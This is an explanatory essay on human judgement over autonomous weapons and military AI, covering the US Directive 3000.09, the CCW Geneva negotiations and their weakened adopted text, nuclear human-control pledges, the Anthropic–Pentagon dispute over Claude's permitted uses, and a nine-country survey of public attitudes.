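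Combining the conditions like this makes systems easier to compare, but it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. In one case, the paper requires a total of 0.875, so a system that scored only 0.6 for override and was perfect otherwise would pass with 0.88. For lethal force, a minimum for each condition would be safer, because a complete audit afterwards does not help the people whom a faster override could have saved.

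Some agents could meet all four conditions. One example is an agent that spends an hour comparing new images with a fixed list of parked military aircraft, with no memory of earlier missions and no permission to add targets. An agent that had to maintain air superiority over a sector for a month would be much harder to judge in advance. It would meet situations nobody had listed, revise its own goals and carry lessons from one day to the next. Its commander would have to renew her judgement throughout the month, and she would need people who could check what the agent had started to treat as a threat.

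## What do governments and treaties require of human judgement?

Few written rules require the conditions a commander needs to judge strikes in advance, such as a foreseeable setting, a short mission and a way to stop it. Diplomats in Geneva had a draft in December 2025 that came close to requiring these, but the text they adopted nine months later is less demanding and not binding. Meanwhile, armed forces operate under the general law of war and their own governments' policies.

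### "Appropriate levels" in American policy

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even the functions of a single weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and a commander who chooses the area, hours and type of target before launch can satisfy it.

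The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is firmer about procedure. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Some crew-supervised defences, such as those that shoot down missiles heading for a ship, are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in an emergency. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though people often assume it does. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026 still cited the 2023 version, so the rule had not changed by then.

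The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 focuses on speed. Davidovic quotes its promise of "unleashing AI agent development and experimentation" for battle management and decision support, which is the plan behind the Agent Network. A few days later the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets a person direct many uncrewed vehicles in plain language. The operator would state the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities, and the software would work out the rest. The strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, which soon caused trouble with a supplier.

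The directive applies to weapons. If the new software sends armed drones to attack without further human action, the drones and the software together need a senior review. A separate agent that only ranks targets for a headquarters does not need this review, even if the staff accept nearly every target it ranks first.

### "Meaningful" and "context-appropriate"

Campaigners want a stricter test, "meaningful human control". *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) says this usually means that a person must understand what the system is doing, monitor it in real time, be able to step in, and be answerable for the result. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that fail this kind of test and any that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

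The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and their compromise phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase left much undefined. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair was still asking states whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before a system chose its target.

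The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), made the phrase more specific. Under the draft, states should limit what types of target a weapon may attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during the mission. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should deactivate or destroy itself.

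The three phrases lead to different conclusions about a drone that flies without a radio link and searches an area for a type of armoured vehicle.

| Wording | What people must do | Is the drone allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US directive) | Judge the use of force, at a stage that suits the weapon | Yes, after senior review or a waiver |
| "Meaningful human control" (campaigners) | Understand, monitor, intervene and answer for the result | No, because nobody can monitor it or step in |
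| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (December 2025 draft) | Anticipate the effects and limit targets, area, time and number of attacks | Yes, within those limits and with a way to shut itself down |

Even the draft contained no figures, so one army could have called 80 minutes over a town a limited duration while another could have called it reckless.

### Two words change places

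The experts held the final session of their three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. One of their longest arguments was over the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made transcript, shows why the word order mattered to states.

Israel's delegate said that the old word order encouraged people to read the phrase as meaning continuous human control of a weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through a system's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain preferred the new order because an army also needs controls that no person operates, such as a software boundary that a drone cannot cross. Greece accepted the change for nearly the opposite reason, because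 it thought the text made clear that people exercise the control.

Ireland wanted people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and could not work in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The objection is sound for missile defence but much weaker for a drone that searches for an hour, and the rules for the two could differ.

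The Red Cross's delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which need not mean direct control of the weapon. The Red Cross was not asking for constant supervision, although it is often thought to favour it. But the delegate insisted that the practical limits were a minimum. The Red Cross asked states to restore two limits that the latest draft had lost, one on the number of attacks and one allowing these weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Other objects, such as a school used for military purposes, are military only while that use lasts.

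### What the September text lost

The chair had already removed one paragraph before the final night. In the December draft, that paragraph said states "shall refrain" from making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to a UN transcript of the Thursday session, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for going further and urged delegations not to cut any more.

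Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states cut more from the draft, with Russia and the United States among those insisting on changes. The adopted text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. By this account, it covers compliance with humanitarian law only, whereas the draft referred to international law in general. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States sought flexibility over how people exercise judgement.

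The last of those cuts probably matters most. In its working paper on the July draft, ICRC (2026) had argued that the four requirements help implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A commander cannot limit effects that she cannot predict, and investigators cannot reconstruct a strike if there is no record of how the system chose it. The general law still forbids indiscriminate attacks, but the text gives weapon designers fewer specific requirements to meet.

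The adopted text still keeps a requirement for control and human judgement, prohibitions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and measures on responsibility. The chair called it "a monumental result" when presenting it to a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

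States also disagree about how much the retained words require. Before states adopted the text without a vote, Türkiye said, according to a UN transcript, that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. If every state decides for itself what meets the requirement, the wording adds almost no limits to those already in the law of war.

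### Are decision-support systems covered?

The December draft mostly did not cover AI systems that propose targets for a person to approve. It defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Lavender and Maven, as their users describe them, leave approval to a person, so they fall outside that definition whether the person takes an hour or 20 seconds. Under the draft, states were to reduce automation bias, but only among people who use autonomous weapons.

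In September the chair recorded how the group understood the revised definition. Whether a system meets it depends on what the system can do, not what its designers intended. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system is an autonomous weapon. A Ukrainian drone that follows the vehicle its pilot locked on to would then probably be outside the definition, while a drone sent to find fuel tanks would be inside it.

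This emphasis on what a system can do could later affect how targeting software is classified. A platform that can fire weapons without approval might count as an autonomous weapon even if officers normally approve each strike. A government could avoid that classification by designing the platform so that it cannot fire until a person clicks to approve.

Despite the gap, the general duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply no matter how an army found its target. Davidovic argues that some agents would be incompatible with the Geneva wording because they take over the judgement it requires, but that wording may not cover an agent that only advises.

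### November: two more years

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument. Seventy of them are parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its membership. Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations. The UN General Assembly had earlier asked the convention's parties to finish the text "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations.

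The conference ran by consensus, so these majorities were not enough. On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop the instrument and advise on its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026.

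Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules, and reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several meetings that week. In September, Russia's delegate had said that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

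States that want a treaty could negotiate one in another forum where no single government has a veto. Such a treaty could set a standard that other states come under pressure to follow. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the states that make and use most of these weapons would probably not join.

### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to make promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States jointly declared that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel joined neither declaration.

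The American and Chinese promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president could keep it while relying on a warning system that no person had checked. The three-country declaration also covers the steps that inform the decision, which would include the kind of alarm that Stanislav Petrov doubted in 1983. Neither specifies how much time or independent evidence the person must have. Both are political commitments, and no outside inspector can examine a nuclear command system to see whether a government is keeping them.

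Leaders also give up little by promising that humans will make the launch decision, because they have strong reasons of their own to keep it. They have fewer reasons to keep human analysts at every earlier step, where software could save minutes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The law and the directive both allow some uses that a supplier may not want to support. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 it demanded that the company allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

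In a statement on 26 February 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models were not reliable enough to run weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also argued that AI surveillance could assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of anybody's life, and that the law had not caught up. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

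The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. The department objected on principle and would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation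 under a separate statute while it considered the case. It weighed Anthropic's financial losses against having judges manage military purchases during a war. Neither court had made a final ruling at that point.

Claude was part of Maven during the strikes on Iran, so the dispute was not about whether the model could help choose targets. Amodei had different reasons for his two refusals. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of their reliability, which is a matter of prediction, so better test results could remove that objection. His objection to mass surveillance would apply even to a perfect model, because it concerns what a government should be able to do to its citizens.

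### Who may set the limits?

The Pentagon has a good democratic argument against letting suppliers restrict how the armed forces use their software. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss a company's management. An officer also needs to know before an operation whether her software will work. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, the armed forces would have to plan around many different company policies, some of which a foreign investor or a cautious lawyer might have shaped.

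Yet a company that declines a sale does not take command of the armed forces, because the government can buy from another supplier, as it did. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails, and it can act on that knowledge by limiting use in the contract. The company's case is weaker if it can change the terms once the armed forces depend on the product, or if there is no other supplier.

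OpenAI's agreement took a middle course by ruling out the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This gives the public rules contractual force, but the limit would change if the Pentagon rewrote its directive, which requires only an "appropriate" level of judgement. Congress could fix the limit in a statute, which neither a company nor a defence secretary could change alone.

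### What the public will accept

Jungherr and colleagues studied what voters think about military AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them in January 2026, in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers had registered their hypotheses beforehand. They asked about six uses of military AI, three lethal and three not. In each group, the AI advised a person, acted with a person in the loop, or acted by itself.

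Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. Across all six uses, the strongest predictor of support was believing that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions mainly affected views of fully autonomous lethal force. Its small effect on views of the other uses is more interesting, because opposing fully autonomous lethal force is close to what that moral opposition means.

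People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some respondents consider military AI dangerous but necessary because rivals will have it too. The survey cannot confirm this because it measured correlations between opinions, not their causes. In Europe, distrust of Russia was associated with higher support, which is consistent with the explanation.

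The interviews took place before the war with Iran and the strike on the school at Minab, so opinion may have changed. Respondents also judged brief descriptions, in which a machine that advises a person sounds reassuring, without being told how long the person would have to decide.
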